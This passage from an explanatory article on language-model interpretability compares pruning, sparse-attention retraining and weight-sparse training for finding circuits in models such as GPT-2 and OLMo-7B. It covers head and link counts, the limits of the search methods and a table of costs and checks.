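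They set $\tau$ to 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and to 2.29 for the open model OLMo-7B, whose original loss was 2.25. At these limits, perplexity is about 2% higher than the original for GPT-2 and 4% higher for OLMo. Only 0.22% of the links in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo stayed open. In a text of 64 tokens, a GPT-2 head uses about 5 of its 2,080 possible links.

Draye and colleagues next looked for the smallest set of heads that kept 90% of the logit difference. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the sparse version needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. On other tasks, including indirect object identification, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links between tokens.

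The reduction in links is partly a direct result of training, which had already closed more than 99% of them. The reduction in heads is more informative, but it may depend on the search method. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of replacing each one alone, which works badly when heads can substitute for one another. A better search might find fewer than 61 heads in the original model and narrow the gap.

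They also traced how transcoder features influence one another in GPT-2. In the sparse version, 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of each influence, and the calculation took minutes instead of hours. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model whose mechanism was known to be a chain of steps. Transcoders of this kind replaced the chain with several one-step shortcuts. The resulting explanation matched the toy model's behaviour but hid the chain, so a simple graph of features could still be wrong.

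The retrained model's loss is close to the original's, and an extra term in training keeps its outputs close too. But its weights have changed, and the drop from 61 heads to 9 suggests that it copies letters differently. So an explanation of the retrained model may not hold for the original's answers.

### Choosing between the approaches

| | Prune the existing model | Make its attention sparse | Train a weight-sparse model |
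|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The search for a subnetwork | Further training, then a search | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model, then a search |
| Lost ability | None in the deployed model | Slight on ordinary text | Large for the same compute |
| Model explained | The one already in use | The retrained one | The new one, or tentatively a dense model linked by bridges |
| Checks still needed | Sufficiency, necessity, random subnetworks and new wordings | The same, and a comparison with the original if the explanation is meant to cover it | The same, and tests of the bridges if the explanation is meant to cover a dense model |

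SPADE belongs in the first column because it leaves the deployed model unchanged. SparseCBM is a mixed case because it prunes after training but explains only a fine-tuned model.

Pruning a deployed model is the best way to explain an answer it has already given. When choosing a model for a new purpose, it makes sense to try a readable model first, as Rudin recommends, if the data fit into a few meaningful variables. If the task needs a language model, sparse attention is far more practical than sparse weights, but the developer should deploy the sparse version so that the explanation applies to the model people use.

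A developer who keeps using the original model can still use the sparse version to predict which heads the original relies on. For example, if nine heads copy letters in the sparse version, the developer can ablate the same nine heads in the original. If copying then fails much more often than after ablating nine random heads from the same layers, the original probably relies on those heads too.
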